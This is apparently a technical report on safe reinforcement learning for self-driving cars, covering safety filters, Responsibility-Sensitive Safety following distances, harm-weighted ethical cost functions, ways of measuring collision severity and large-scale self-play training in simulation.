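| Algorithm | Waymo: cost | Waymo: success | nuPlan: cost | nuPlan: success |
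|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 2.00 → 1.52* | 88% → 82%* | 3.26 → 1.33 | 79% → 78% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2.03 → 1.54* | 81% → 90%* | 1.57 → 1.15* | 72% → 66%* |
| TRPO-PID | 1.15 → 1.22 | 67% → 92%* | 2.49 → 5.17* | 52% → 71%* |
| OnCRPO | 2.61 → 1.60* | 82% → 83% | 1.56 → 3.52 | 92% → 74%* |
| P3O | 1.96 → 1.25* | 89% → 93% | 3.24 → 2.75* | 78% → 85%* |

Results improved significantly in ten of the 20 comparisons and worsened significantly in four. The worst were on nuPlan, where TRPO-PID's cost more than doubled and OnCRPO's success rate fell by 18 percentage points. Only P3O had lower costs and higher success rates on both sets. CPO drove more cautiously and reached its destination less often.

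For the significant improvements, Keswani and Bhattacharyya report effect sizes *r* of 0.65 to 0.86 for success and 0.70 to 0.83 for cost, including tests where they trained on one set of scenes and evaluated on the other. By convention, an *r* above 0.5 is large. They calculate *r* by dividing a test statistic by the square root of the sample size. They report an *r* of 0.85 for a rise in success from 81 to 90 per cent, but over all 1,000 scenes that rise could give at most 0.30. The calculation must therefore leave out scenes where the outcome didn't change. The large values show that the outcomes that changed were mostly improvements, but not that the outcome changed in most scenes.

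The predictions also made the policies less sensitive to noise. When the researchers added random errors to the distance readings, the average cost of CPO rose from about 2 to more than 10 without the predictions, but stayed below 3 with them. They did not test more realistic sensor faults, such as distortion from rain or fog.

### Checking an action before the car carries it out

A *safety filter*, also called a shield, sits between the policy and the car. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes three kinds. The first removes unsafe actions from the list of choices, the second rejects an unsafe proposal, and the third changes it to a nearby safe one. For example, if the policy proposes accelerating at 2 metres per second squared and the highest safe value is −1, the third kind applies −1. During training, the learner should then record −1 as the action taken, because otherwise it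 would credit the unsafe proposal with the safe result. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' planner with hard limits is a related design, but its policy proposes desires instead of actions.

A filter judges an action by predicting what will happen next. The one in *Human-aligned Safe Reinforcement Learning for Highway On-Ramp Merging in Dense Traffic* (2025) simulates the ego vehicle's path under the proposed action, predicts the movements of nearby cars, and checks for collisions. Other filters consider every position that another road user could reach. These filters are less likely to miss a danger, but they may leave the car no room to merge in dense traffic.

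A filter that looks only one step ahead can approve a series of actions that ends in a crash. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, give the example of accelerating towards a green light, which is safe until the light turns red and the car has too little room to stop. Their filter rates a whole manoeuvre by multiplying the probabilities that each step is safe, so a manoeuvre of twenty steps that are each 99 per cent safe is rated 82 per cent safe.

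Ascari and colleagues' filter makes each manoeuvre more or less likely in proportion to its safety, but doesn't forbid any. If a policy is equally likely to choose either of two manoeuvres, one 90 per cent safe and the other 10 per cent safe, the filter changes the odds to nine to one, so the car still picks the dangerous one in a tenth of cases. In a grid world, a simple map of square cells, the filter led to 83 per cent fewer violations during training than a Lagrangian method. The researchers assumed that the safety rules were correct and the sensors were perfect.

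### A safe following distance at 100 km/h

Researchers at Mobileye, a maker of driver-assistance technology, developed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules that a filter can enforce. The rules, set out in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017), are meant to keep a car from ever causing a crash and to let it compensate for reasonable mistakes by others. If everyone followed the rules, no crashes would occur. RSS doesn't guarantee that a car will never be in a crash, because a car boxed in by traffic on all sides can't stop the others from hitting it.

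For a car following another in the same lane, *Efficient statistical validation with edge cases to evaluate Highly Automated Vehicles* (2020) gives the minimum distance as

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho a)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}$$

Here $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes the rear car accelerates at *a* during that time and then brakes at $b_r$ or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than $b_f$. The first three terms add up to the rear car's stopping distance, and the last is the front car's. A negative result means no gap is needed.

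Suppose both cars travel at 100 km/h, or 27.8 metres per second. Assume a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared, and braking of 6 for the rear car and 8 for the front car. Then

$$d_{\min} = 13.9 + 0.25 + 69.0 - 48.2 \approx 35 \text{ metres}$$

Now suppose the gap is only 30 metres and the policy proposes accelerating at 1 metre per second squared. The gap is too short, so RSS requires the *proper response*, which here is to brake. The filter replaces the proposed acceleration with −6 metres per second squared. Once the car has slowed to 95 km/h, the required distance is 28 metres. If the front car has kept its speed, the gap is now long enough and the policy can take over again.

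*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally verifies that the rules prevent collisions between cars in the same lane, provided the cars respond as required. Cars approaching head-on share the responsibility for braking. The result also depends on the numbers engineers put into the formula, which Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say need to be settled with regulators. For example, if the rear car can brake at only 4 metres per second squared, the required distance doubles to 69 metres.

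### Collisions during and after training

A filter can also protect the car during training, when a Lagrangian method has not yet found a high enough penalty. Yan, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning of Autonomous Highway Driving*, measured collisions during and after training. Their policy chooses whether to speed up, hold speed, slow down or change lanes. A filter checks the gaps to the vehicles ahead and behind in both lanes, using a safe-distance rule similar to the one in RSS, and looks up the permitted actions in a table.

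For instance, if the car ahead is too close but no other car is, the table permits slowing down or changing lanes. If the first network selects going faster, the filter rejects this and a second network chooses among the other three actions. If that network selects holding the speed, the filter rejects this too, and a third network chooses between the remaining two. The system has 11 networks, one for each possible set of two or more actions.

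The table below gives the percentage of episodes without a collision, first during training and then after it. The simple filter tries actions in order of their estimated value and takes the first that passes its distance check. In the last three rows, other cars sometimes force their way into the ego vehicle's lane.

| Task | No safety method | Lagrangian limit | Simple filter | Yan and colleagues |
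|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes | 0 / 8.6 | 89.5 / 96.9 | 100 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Joining a motorway | 0 / 97.3 | 84.6 / 57.1 | 99.8 / 100 | 100 / 100 |
| Leaving a motorway | 0 / 62.1 | 18.6 / 40.0 | 99.6 / 99.7 | 100 / 100 |
| Two lanes, forced lane changes | 0 / 5.0 | 79.2 / 37.9 | 75.5 / 38.0 | 100 / 92.9 |
| Joining, forced lane changes | 4.7 / 62.0 | 5.7 / 48.7 | 36.4 / 89.7 | 100 / 95.4 |
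| Leaving, forced lane changes | 0 / 27.5 | 43.1 / 64.2 | 19.9 / 66.6 | 100 / 92.7 |

In ordinary traffic, both filters prevented nearly all collisions from the start of training, but the Lagrangian method did not. The details of the filter mattered more with forced lane changes. The simple filter's two-lane result after training rose from 38.0 to 87.5 per cent once it included Yan and colleagues' rules for lanes and for cars that straddle a lane line. Yan and colleagues' own system had no collisions during training with forced lane changes but crashed in 5 to 7 per cent of episodes afterwards. The reason is unclear, since the same filter was active throughout.

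In a separate test on a multi-lane road, the system had no collisions in ordinary traffic and a collision rate of 13.4 per cent with forced lane changes. The collision-free result covers about 1,000 episodes of up to 40 seconds, or less than 300 km of driving, while US drivers average one police-reported crash every 830,000 km or so. The simulated cars drove at no more than 36 km/h, and the filter received the exact positions of all other vehicles from CARLA.

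When the cars ahead and behind are both too close and the other lane is blocked, the filter's table permits only holding the current speed. It lists this as safe, even though the car ahead may be about to brake. RSS would require the ego vehicle to brake, because the following driver is responsible for keeping a safe distance. Braking protects the people in the car ahead but risks the ego vehicle's passengers being hit from behind.

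### What the guarantees depend on

| Design | What it guarantees | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on average cost | Average cost stays within the limit | Training has found such a policy, and traffic is like that in training |
| Exact reachability | The car can stay in safe states if it starts in one | The vehicle model is right, disturbances stay within their assumed range, and the car takes the safe action |
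| Learned reachability as a cost | Average cost stays within the limit | As for average cost; it reflects real danger only if the estimate is accurate |
| Predictive safety representations | Nothing by themselves | – |
| Filter that changes the odds | Unsafe actions become less likely | Safety estimates are accurate |
| RSS filter | The car doesn't cause the types of collision the rules cover | Perception, response time, braking and the behaviour of others match the assumptions |

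Yan and colleagues describe hard constraints as guaranteeing safety by construction. The last row of the table shows why this claim needs qualifying. The 35-metre gap at 100 km/h is exactly enough under the assumed numbers. If the front car brakes and one of the assumptions is wrong, the ego vehicle hits it:

| What goes wrong | Closing speed at impact |
|---|---|
| The road is wet and the ego vehicle brakes at 4 metres per second squared instead of 6 | 60 km/h |
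| The ego vehicle takes 1 second to respond instead of 0.5 | 53 km/h |
| The front car hits a stationary lorry and stops dead | 87 km/h |

The filter would have allowed every action up to that point. It also assumes that a safe gap will stay safe long enough for the ego vehicle to respond, which can fail when another car cuts in during a forced lane change. If the sensors miss a pedestrian, the filter has no distance to check.

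Engineers can allow for some of these failures. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) develops filters that tolerate delayed observations and tests them in CARLA. For missed objects, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues propose at least two independent sensing systems. If each fails dangerously once in about 30,000 hours and the failures are independent, both fail together about once in a billion hours. But thick fog or an unusual object could make both systems fail at once.

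The strongest argument for hard constraints is that engineers can test the assumptions separately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that engineers who rely on miles driven would have to restart the count after every change to the planning software. A distance rule stays the same when engineers retrain the policy, and they can measure braking on a wet track in an afternoon. But they need data from real traffic to learn how hard other drivers brake and how often sensors miss a person.

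## Simulation experiments that weigh severity and who is hurt

Under a limit on the number of collisions, one that dents a bumper counts the same as one that kills a cyclist. Some researchers instead estimate how badly a collision would hurt each person and use that estimate to train or steer the car. Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp (2022), in *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles*, derived a formula for this estimate from US crash reports. They used it in a conventional path planner, and Li and Okhrin later used it in reinforcement learning.

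### From mass, speed and angle to harm

The formula first calculates the delta-v of each party. For road user A in a collision with B, it is

$$\Delta v_A = \frac{m_B}{m_A + m_B}\,w \quad \text{with} \quad w^2 = v_A^2 - 2\,v_A v_B \cos\alpha + v_B^2$$

where *m* is mass, *v* is speed, α is the angle between the two directions of travel and *w* is the closing speed. If both travel the same way, *w* equals the difference between their speeds, and if they meet head-on it equals the sum. The formula again assumes that the two move on together after the impact, a simplification that *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) also adopts. Real vehicles bounce apart slightly, which makes both values somewhat larger.

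A logistic curve then turns delta-v into harm:

$$H = \frac{1}{1 + e^{\,c_0 - c_1 \Delta v - c_a}}$$

*H* is the probability of a serious injury (level 3 or higher, as in HABIT's pedestrian curve). Li and Okhrin set $c_0$ to 4.457 and $c_1$ to 0.177, with delta-v in metres per second. The correction $c_a$ is 0.244 for a side impact and −0.431 for a rear impact, and the examples below use 0 for a frontal impact.

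*H* is about serious injury, so it helps to compare it with curves for deaths. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019), an early attempt to train cars to make unavoidable crashes less severe, uses a German curve for pedestrian deaths, $1/(1 + e^{6.9 - 0.09v})$, where *v* is the impact speed in km/h. For people in cars, *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021) gives the chance that a two-vehicle collision is fatal as $(\Delta v/31.74)^4$, with $\Delta v$ in metres per second.

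The table applies these formulas to two crashes. The first is the earlier example of a 1,500 kg car hitting a standing 75 kg pedestrian at 50 km/h. In the second, cars of 1,000 and 2,000 kg collide head-on at 50 km/h each, so the closing speed is 100 km/h.

| Person | Delta-v | Serious injury (*H*) | Death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 47.6 km/h | 11% | 8% |
| Occupant of the car that hits the pedestrian | 2.4 km/h | 1.3% | practically 0 |
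| Occupant of the 1,000 kg car | 66.7 km/h | 24% | 12% |
| Occupant of the 2,000 kg car | 33.3 km/h | 6% | 0.7% |

In the head-on crash, people in the lighter car have about four times the risk of serious injury but 16 times the risk of death, because the fatality curve rises with the fourth power of delta-v. If the aim were to prevent deaths, a policy trained on serious injuries would therefore give too little weight to the most violent crashes. Geisslinger and colleagues deliberately avoid ranking death above a lifelong disability. The curves are also uncertain. The 2019 paper uses the same fourth-power curve, written in miles per hour, for severe injury instead of death.

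The pedestrian's 11 per cent is implausibly low, since the pedestrian curve that Ramesh and colleagues use gives 70 per cent at the same impact speed. Geisslinger and colleagues fitted separate curves for people inside and outside vehicles, but Li and Okhrin list only one set of coefficients, and its corrections for side and rear impacts suit car occupants. If they also used that set for pedestrians, they weighted a pedestrian's injuries in training at about a sixth of what they should have.

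Like HABIT's curve, the formula leaves out the height of the vehicle's front. A US study attached to a letter to the California Transportation Commission (2026) examines how front height and impact speed together affect pedestrians. The formula also leaves out age, which Geisslinger and colleagues exclude on ethical grounds.

### Training a policy on everyone's risk

Li and Okhrin calculate a risk for every road user near the car's planned path. Their program first checks whether the outlines of the car and the other road user would overlap if both followed their most likely paths. If not, the risk is zero, even when the car passes a cyclist with 30 centimetres to spare, as long as the cyclist is predicted to ride straight on. If the outlines overlap, the program sets the collision probability to $e^{-D^2/2}$, where *D* is the distance to the other road user's expected position, measured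 in standard deviations of the prediction. At two standard deviations, this is 14 per cent. The program multiplies the probability by *H* separately for the ego vehicle and the other party, and keeps the highest value along the path.

The "ethical" cost combines three quantities with equal weights:

$$J_{\text{ethical}} = 3.33\,(J_B + J_E + J_M)$$

$J_B$ is the average risk of all road users, including the ego vehicle. $J_E$ is the average difference in risk between any two of them. $J_M$ is the worst harm that anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power of at least 1. The "selfish" cost counts only the ego vehicle's average risk, multiplied by 10.

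The equality term can favor an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose the passenger's risk is 0.01 and a cyclist's is 0.05. The average is 0.03 and the difference is 0.04, which add up to 0.07. If both risks were 0.06, the average would be 0.06 and the difference zero, for a total of 0.06. The second option has the lower cost if the worst possible harm is the same, even though both people face more risk. The average-risk term counteracts this only when the shared risk is high enough.

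Li and Okhrin trained their policies in MetaDrive for 1.5 million time steps on 1,300 scenes from Waymo's recordings and tested them on 75 others. They used Lagrangian training to keep the total cost under a limit. The policies received accurate positions and speeds for the eight nearest vehicles and the four nearest pedestrians or cyclists. The experiment therefore assumes perfect perception of these road users, but a fifth pedestrian waiting at the kerb would be missing from the input.

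The cost was close to zero in most moments of the recorded traffic, with occasional spikes. To address this, the researchers used *prioritised replay*, in which the program trains more often on stored moments where its predictions of future reward or cost were furthest off. It also gives more weight to whichever of the two errors is larger, up to a ratio of five to one. For example, an ordinary moment with a reward error of 0.1 and a cost error of 0.01 has a priority of 0.085, while a dangerous one with errors of 0.1 and 1 has a priority of 0.85. If the program sampled in proportion to priority, it would train on the dangerous moment ten times as often. A correction reduces the weight of each repeated moment so that the networks don't overestimate how common danger is.

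The table shows the average calculated risks in the test scenes.

| Training | Cost limit | Risk to the ego vehicle | Risk to others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | – | 0.082 | 0.398 |
| Selfish cost | 0.6 | 0.041 | 0.099 |
| Ethical cost | 0.6 | 0.029 | 0.071 |
| Selfish cost | 0.75 | 0.044 | 0.157 |
| Ethical cost | 0.75 | 0.031 | 0.088 |
| Selfish cost | 1.0 | 0.025 | 0.119 |
| Ethical cost | 1.0 | 0.031 | 0.099 |

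At every limit, the ethical cost led to lower risk for others than the selfish cost did. If the reported spread is across the 75 scenes, the gap is about 2.4 standard errors at a limit of 0.6 but only 1.2 at a limit of 1.0.

Other road users got most of the benefit even with the selfish cost, though. At a limit of 0.6, the selfish cost reduced their risk by 75 per cent compared with training on the reward alone, and the ethical cost reduced it by 82 per cent. This is probably because a crash between two cars endangers people in both, so a car that avoids one to protect its own occupants also protects those in the other car. The same reasoning doesn't apply to pedestrians, because hitting one barely harms the car's occupants. Li and Okhrin report a single figure for all other road users, so the results don't show how much pedestrians and cyclists gained.

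Li and Okhrin also conclude that protecting others makes the ego vehicle safer. This holds at limits of 0.6 and 0.75, but at 1.0 the ego vehicle's risk was higher with the ethical cost (0.031) than with the selfish one (0.025). The two costs are also on different scales. If the ego vehicle's risk is 0.03 and one other road user's is 0.10, the selfish cost is at most 0.3, while the ethical cost is at least 0.45. The same limit therefore requires more caution under the ethical cost, which could by itself explain the lower risk to the ego vehicle.

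Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, instead found a trade-off between the car's own risk and other people's. They used a conventional planner, without reinforcement learning, in 683 simulated scenes. When it minimised the average of the two, the risk to each of the other road users fell by 8.4 to 22.3 per cent compared with minimising only the car's own risk, while the car's own risk rose by 7.5 to 8.7 per cent. Minimising only other people's risk produced the highest total risk, because it put so much risk on the car itself.

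Tolksdorf and colleagues also account for how well others can predict the car's movements. When the car overtakes in a driver's blind spot, its path may be planned exactly, but the driver doesn't know that path, so Tolksdorf and colleagues rate the manoeuvre as riskier from the driver's perspective. They had to set these uncertainties by hand, and the simulated traffic didn't react to the car.

### What each part of the system contributed

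Li and Okhrin also trained versions with one component removed. The table gives the risk to others under the ethical cost.

| Version | Limit 0.6 | Limit 0.75 | Limit 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.071 | 0.088 | 0.099 |
| Without prioritised replay | 0.165 | 0.139 | 0.134 |
| Without memory of earlier time steps | 0.213 | 0.145 | 0.166 |

A fourth version subtracted the ethical cost from the reward instead of limiting it, and the risk to others was 0.158. In the training runs shown, which used a limit of 1.0, only the full system kept its cost within the limit. Without memory, the ethical cost produced a higher risk to others than the selfish cost at a limit of 0.6 (0.213 against 0.158), so an ethical cost function doesn't help much if the algorithm can't learn from it.

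Li and Okhrin selected individual scenes to illustrate dilemmas, so these scenes don't indicate how often the policies crash. In one, the self-driving car follows a cyclist on a narrow road with heavy oncoming traffic. The policy trained on the reward alone and the versions without replay or memory try to overtake, leaving the cyclist very little room. The full system stays behind the cyclist. In another, a car turns onto the main road in front of the self-driving car, which has right of way. The reward-only policy and the version without replay collide with the turning car, while the full system gives way.

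The main results are also calculated risks, not counts of collisions or injuries. They come from the same formulas used in training, so a low score shows that the policy learned what the formulas reward. If the formulas give pedestrians too little weight or leave out the danger of narrow gaps, the test results have the same flaws.

Geisslinger and colleagues compared the risks their planner calculated with the harm in simulated crashes. They ran the planner in 2,000 scenes with an ethical cost function, a selfish one and one that ignored risk. Among the 100 highest risks for each group of road users, the ethical version put vulnerable road users at much lower risk than the selfish version did, while the risk to the self-driving car was similar. But vulnerable road users suffered about the same harm in crashes with both versions. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to errors in the risk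 model and the small number of crashes.

### Fewer collisions but harder impacts

*DriveVLM-RL* (Huang, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) measures impact speed as well as the number of collisions. During training, a program that links images and text compares an overhead view of the scene with two fixed descriptions, one of a clear road and one of two cars that have collided. The reward rises as the view more closely matches the first description. When a detector spots a person, a bicycle, a motorcycle or an animal, a larger model examines three camera frames and describes the danger, and its description also affects the reward. The trained policy runs without these models and relies on an overhead map that CARLA draws from its own exact data, so this experiment also assumes perfect perception.

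They compared the system with VLM-RL, their earlier method, which uses only the fixed descriptions. They trained both methods with and without a collision penalty to test whether a car could learn to avoid crashes from the descriptions alone.

| Training | Method | Collisions per episode | Average impact speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without collision penalty | VLM-RL | 0.13 | 4.59 km/h |
| Without collision penalty | DriveVLM-RL | 0.20 | 0.69 km/h |
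| With collision penalty | VLM-RL | 0.10 | 10.09 km/h |
| With collision penalty | DriveVLM-RL | 0.20 | 1.75 km/h |

VLM-RL collides less often in both cases, but the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed. At the average speeds without a penalty, a VLM-RL collision has about 44 times the energy of a DriveVLM-RL collision, and VLM-RL's impact energy per episode is about 29 times as high.

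These figures come from very few crashes. Huang and colleagues tested three training runs of each method on ten routes, so 0.13 and 0.20 correspond to about four and six collisions. The average of 1.75 km/h has a standard deviation of 3.02, which is possible only if two of the three runs averaged close to zero and the third about 5 km/h. All four average speeds are well below those at which pedestrians usually die. The experiment shows that the two measures can rank methods differently, but not that DriveVLM-RL would kill fewer people.

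In a hypothetical case at higher speeds, judging policies by their number of collisions would favor the one that causes more deaths. Suppose that over the same distance one policy hits ten pedestrians at 15 km/h and another hits two at 60 km/h. By the German fatality curve, the first would cause about 0.04 deaths and the second about 0.37, roughly nine times as many.

Average impact speed can mislead as well, for the same reason as HABIT's average injury risk. A better measure adds up the probability of death over all collisions and divides by the distance:

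$$\text{expected deaths per km} = \frac{1}{\text{km driven}}\sum_j P_{\text{death},\,j}$$

where *j* runs over everyone involved in a collision. The distance matters because a car that hardly moves has few opportunities to crash. One of the policies that Huang and colleagues trained for comparison had a reward of −1 for a collision and 0 otherwise. It collided in 8 per cent of training episodes, compared with 19 per cent for DriveVLM-RL. But it drove only 14 metres per episode on average and had 131 collisions per kilometre, compared with 1.6.

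Total collision counts also don't show who was hit. When trained without a collision penalty, VLM-RL hit vehicles in 17 per cent of its final training episodes, compared with 23 per cent for DriveVLM-RL. But VLM-RL hit pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists more often, in 34 per cent of episodes compared with 27 per cent. Huang and colleagues attribute this to VLM-RL's fixed descriptions, which mention only car accidents. The difference is uncertain because DriveVLM-RL's total number of such collisions varied widely between runs (476 on average, with a standard deviation of 176, compared with 608 for VLM-RL).

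DriveVLM-RL still had a lower average impact speed than VLM-RL in four simulated towns not used in training, at 4.9 km/h compared with 11.0 km/h. However, both reached their destination on fewer than 7 per cent of routes, so neither could drive competently there.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Risk-anticipatory autonomous driving strategies considering vehicles' weights*, built severity into the reward. Their measure of danger on a motorway depends on the weight of the surrounding vehicles, and they judge the resulting policy by the energy that potential collisions would release. They report that it reduced both the likelihood and the consequences of potential accidents. Weight is a sensible guide to the danger for the car's own occupants, who are worse off in a collision with a lorry than with a small car. But the danger to people in or on the other vehicle is greater when that vehicle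 is lighter, because the lighter party undergoes the larger change in velocity (delta-v). A car that keeps away from lorries by driving closer to motorcyclists would protect its passengers but put the motorcyclists at greater risk.

### How to share risk between passengers and others

Li and Okhrin count a given chance of a given injury the same for everybody, with no extra weight for pedestrians or cyclists. With an accurate harm formula, equal weights already protect people outside the car. Suppose a car can either brake in its lane, with a 10 per cent chance of hitting a pedestrian at 30 km/h, or swerve, with the same chance of hitting a wall at that speed. The pedestrian would have a 32 per cent chance of serious injury if hit, by Ramesh and colleagues' curve, and a passenger would have a 5 per cent chance if the car hit the wall, by Li and Okhrin's coefficients. The car should swerve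 unless the passenger counts for more than about 6.6 times as much as the pedestrian.

If the program used the car-occupant coefficients for the pedestrian too, it would calculate almost the same harm for both options. A technical error like this can have the same effect as valuing the passenger several times more highly than the pedestrian.

Others argue that vulnerable road users should get more priority than the harm formula gives them. Geisslinger and colleagues point out that pedestrians and cyclists bring much less danger into traffic because they are light and slow, while almost all road deaths involve motor vehicles. They therefore assign drivers and their vehicles some responsibility for the risk simply because of the vehicles' mass, and count the risk to them for less. The same rule can work against a pedestrian, since it also discounts the risk to people who break traffic rules.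 They acknowledge this difficulty with an example from the philosopher Antti Kauppinen, in which a person who runs into the road may be careless or may be fleeing an attacker, and the car can't tell which.

Another view is that a car has a special duty to protect its occupants, because they have entrusted their safety to it and, like taxi passengers, can't take over in an emergency. Favoring occupants could also save lives overall, if people would otherwise refuse to use cars that might sacrifice them and keep driving themselves. Geisslinger and colleagues cite research showing that passengers have a personal incentive to ride in cars that protect them no matter what. They see this incentive as a reason against favoring occupants, because manufacturers would compete to protect their customers and shift the risk onto people outside the car, who never agreed to it and gain nothing from the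 trip.

*Ethical Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (Evans, de Moura and colleagues, 2020) offers a way to express all three positions. In its theory, road users have moral claims on how the car behaves, and these claims can differ in strength. A designer could give passengers a stronger claim because the car has a duty to them, or pedestrians a stronger one because they are more vulnerable. The theory makes this choice explicit but doesn't settle how strong each claim should be. An empty robotaxi has no occupants to protect, so its policy should arguably accept almost any damage to the car to avoid injuring someone.

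European Union law rules out some of these options. Its requirements for approving fully automated vehicles forbid putting the protection of people inside the vehicle ahead of that of people outside. They also forbid weighting people by personal characteristics when some risk to human life is unavoidable, and they call for the car's strategy to take vulnerability into account. A March 2026 amendment kept these requirements. A purely selfish cost function conflicts with them. Equal weights and priority for vulnerable road users both seem compatible, and the rules don't specify numerical weights.

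### Rare dilemmas and ordinary driving

One objection is that a car almost never has to choose whom to hit. If it has enough time to compare two victims, it usually has enough time to brake, and money spent on moral weights might save more lives if spent on better sensors. The objection is strongest against designs that deal with ethics only in emergencies. In *Ethical decision making for autonomous vehicles*, for example, de Moura, Chatila and Evans propose a program that drives normally until it detects a dilemma, then estimates the harm to each type of road user and applies one of three moral policies. The car may never need this emergency procedure, and if it does, the procedure would depend on split-second predictions of where each person will be.

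Ordinary driving also distributes risk. A car that moves 20 centimetres to the left while passing a cyclist makes the cyclist safer but a head-on crash slightly more likely. Driving faster on a residential street saves the passenger time but puts children at more risk. Li and Okhrin argue that such everyday choices determine how safe and fair traffic is. Geisslinger and colleagues describe dilemmas as extreme cases of the same problem.

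The effects can add up across a fleet. Suppose its cars pass cyclists a million times a day, and a slightly narrower gap raises the cyclist's risk of death from one in a billion to two in a billion per pass. The narrower gap would kill about one more cyclist every three years, although no single pass would look like a moral dilemma.

But a program can weigh such risks only if it can estimate them, and no formula in these experiments is accurate enough to distinguish one death in a billion passes from two. Li and Okhrin's method would assign zero risk in both cases if the outlines didn't overlap. For many everyday choices, a fixed rule, such as a minimum distance for passing cyclists, may therefore protect people better than a calculated trade-off, because it doesn't require an estimate of harm.

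Geisslinger and colleagues combine the two approaches by setting a maximum acceptable risk. Their planner can't overtake a cyclist if that would exceed the maximum and the car can stay behind instead. Among options within the maximum, the planner weighs risk against speed and comfort. If every option exceeds the maximum, it chooses based on risk alone. The maximum can't be zero, because the car would then never move. They don't propose a value, and they argue that society should decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility.

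## Large self-play experiments in simulation

Li and Okhrin trained their policies for 1.5 million time steps. Researchers using *self-play*, where copies of one policy drive many or all of the cars, have trained for about a trillion steps, counting each road user's steps separately. Simulators fast enough for this usually don't record how severe a crash is, but they let the policy practise far more close encounters than recordings of human traffic contain.

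### Copies of the same driver

At the start of training, every simulated car drives almost at random. The same network controls all the cars, so as its policy improves, the traffic around each car improves too. *TerraZero* (2026) calls this an automatic curriculum because the interactions get harder without anyone designing them. Every car also supplies experience, so a scene with 100 cars yields 100 times as much as a scene in which only one car learns. Companies have also adopted the method, and PlusAI's *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it for autonomous trucks.

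Self-play had its early successes in games such as chess and Go. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, point out that driving is different because road users have to coordinate as well as pursue their own goals. Cars can avoid meeting head-on by all keeping left or all keeping right, so a policy can become very good at avoiding its copies by following conventions that people don't share. *SPACeR* (2025) likewise warns that policies that only maximise reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans.

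One remedy is *reward conditioning*, which makes the copies drive differently. At the start of each episode, each simulated driver gets its own random reward weights, including its collision penalty, and the network receives these weights as part of its input. A single network learns a range of driving styles this way. The network doesn't receive the other drivers' weights, so it must learn to handle both careful and reckless drivers. After training, engineers choose a style by setting the weights.

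In the Tartu study, Sisask and colleagues used the collision reward

$$R_{\text{collision}} = -C\,(1 + 0.1v)$$

where *v* is the car's own speed in metres per second and *C* is a random number between 0 and 1. At 14 metres per second, or 50 km/h, the penalty is 2.4*C*. A driver with *C* = 1 loses 2.4 points, more than the 2 points it could earn from all eight waypoints of a full route. A driver with *C* = 0.05 loses 0.12 points, less than half the reward for a single waypoint. The first driver's run also ends with the crash, while drivers with *C* below 0.5 carry on afterwards and can keep collecting points.

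Late in training, Sisask and colleagues checked which drivers were crashing. Drivers with a penalty *C* below 0.1 made up a tenth of the traffic, so about 19 per cent of all pairs of cars included at least one of them. These pairs accounted for 49 per cent of the collisions, which makes them about four times as likely to collide as other pairs. If one driver had a low penalty, the other driver's penalty made little difference. Sisask and colleagues suggest that avoiding a collision takes both drivers, and that one driver has only a limited ability to prevent it alone.

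### Gigaflow's 1.6 billion kilometres

For the largest of these experiments, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues at Apple built a simulator called Gigaflow, described in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). It runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users. Every road user starts at a random place on one of eight maps and has to reach a random destination. One training run covered 1.6 billion km, or 9,500 years of driving, and took less than ten days on a single computer with eight graphics processors.

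Cusumano-Towner and colleagues added some bad drivers to the simulation. Up to 5 per cent of road users occasionally couldn't see other vehicles, and up to 10 per cent braked sharply for no reason. The policy didn't learn from these drivers' experience, but it had to cope with them. To avoid wasting computing time on uneventful driving, the program also discarded the roughly 80 per cent of steps whose result almost exactly matched the network's prediction.

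Gigaflow's collision penalty is α + 0.1*v, with α between 0 and 3. At 14 metres per second, the penalty is between 1.4 and 4.4 points, while reaching a destination earns 1 point. Even the highest penalty is low by the standard of Knox and colleagues. With a 4.4-point penalty, if only these two terms counted, driving would score better than staying parked whenever more than 81 per cent of trips succeeded (4.4/5.4). The trained policy crashed far less often than this threshold allows, which can happen if avoiding a crash takes only a little extra time.

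The penalty also depends only weakly on the severity of the crash, and not at all on who is hit. At the strictest setting, it rises from 3.1 points at 5 km/h to 4.7 at 60 km/h, while a pedestrian's risk of serious injury rises about 14-fold on HABIT's curve.

### What 17.5 years between incidents means

After training, Cusumano-Towner and colleagues let the policy drive among copies of itself. A car averaged more than 3 million km, or 17.5 years of continuous driving, between incidents. Incidents included any collision, however gentle, and any departure from the road. For comparison, they cite averages of about 829,000 km per police-reported crash in the US and 24,800 km per crash in a study of ride-hailing drivers in San Francisco.

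The test conditions were easier than those in training. Each world contained 50 cars, all controlled by the same policy and set to the strictest collision penalty. The researchers removed the random disturbances to the cars' movements, used regular traffic lights, and let the cars make 15 decisions a second instead of about three. The cars also treated vehicles as 10 cm larger on each side than they really were, as a safety margin. No car could exceed 72 km/h, and judging by the figures, they averaged about 20 km/h. The vehicles were all at least 2 metres long and 1.5 metres wide, so the tests included no pedestrians or cyclists.

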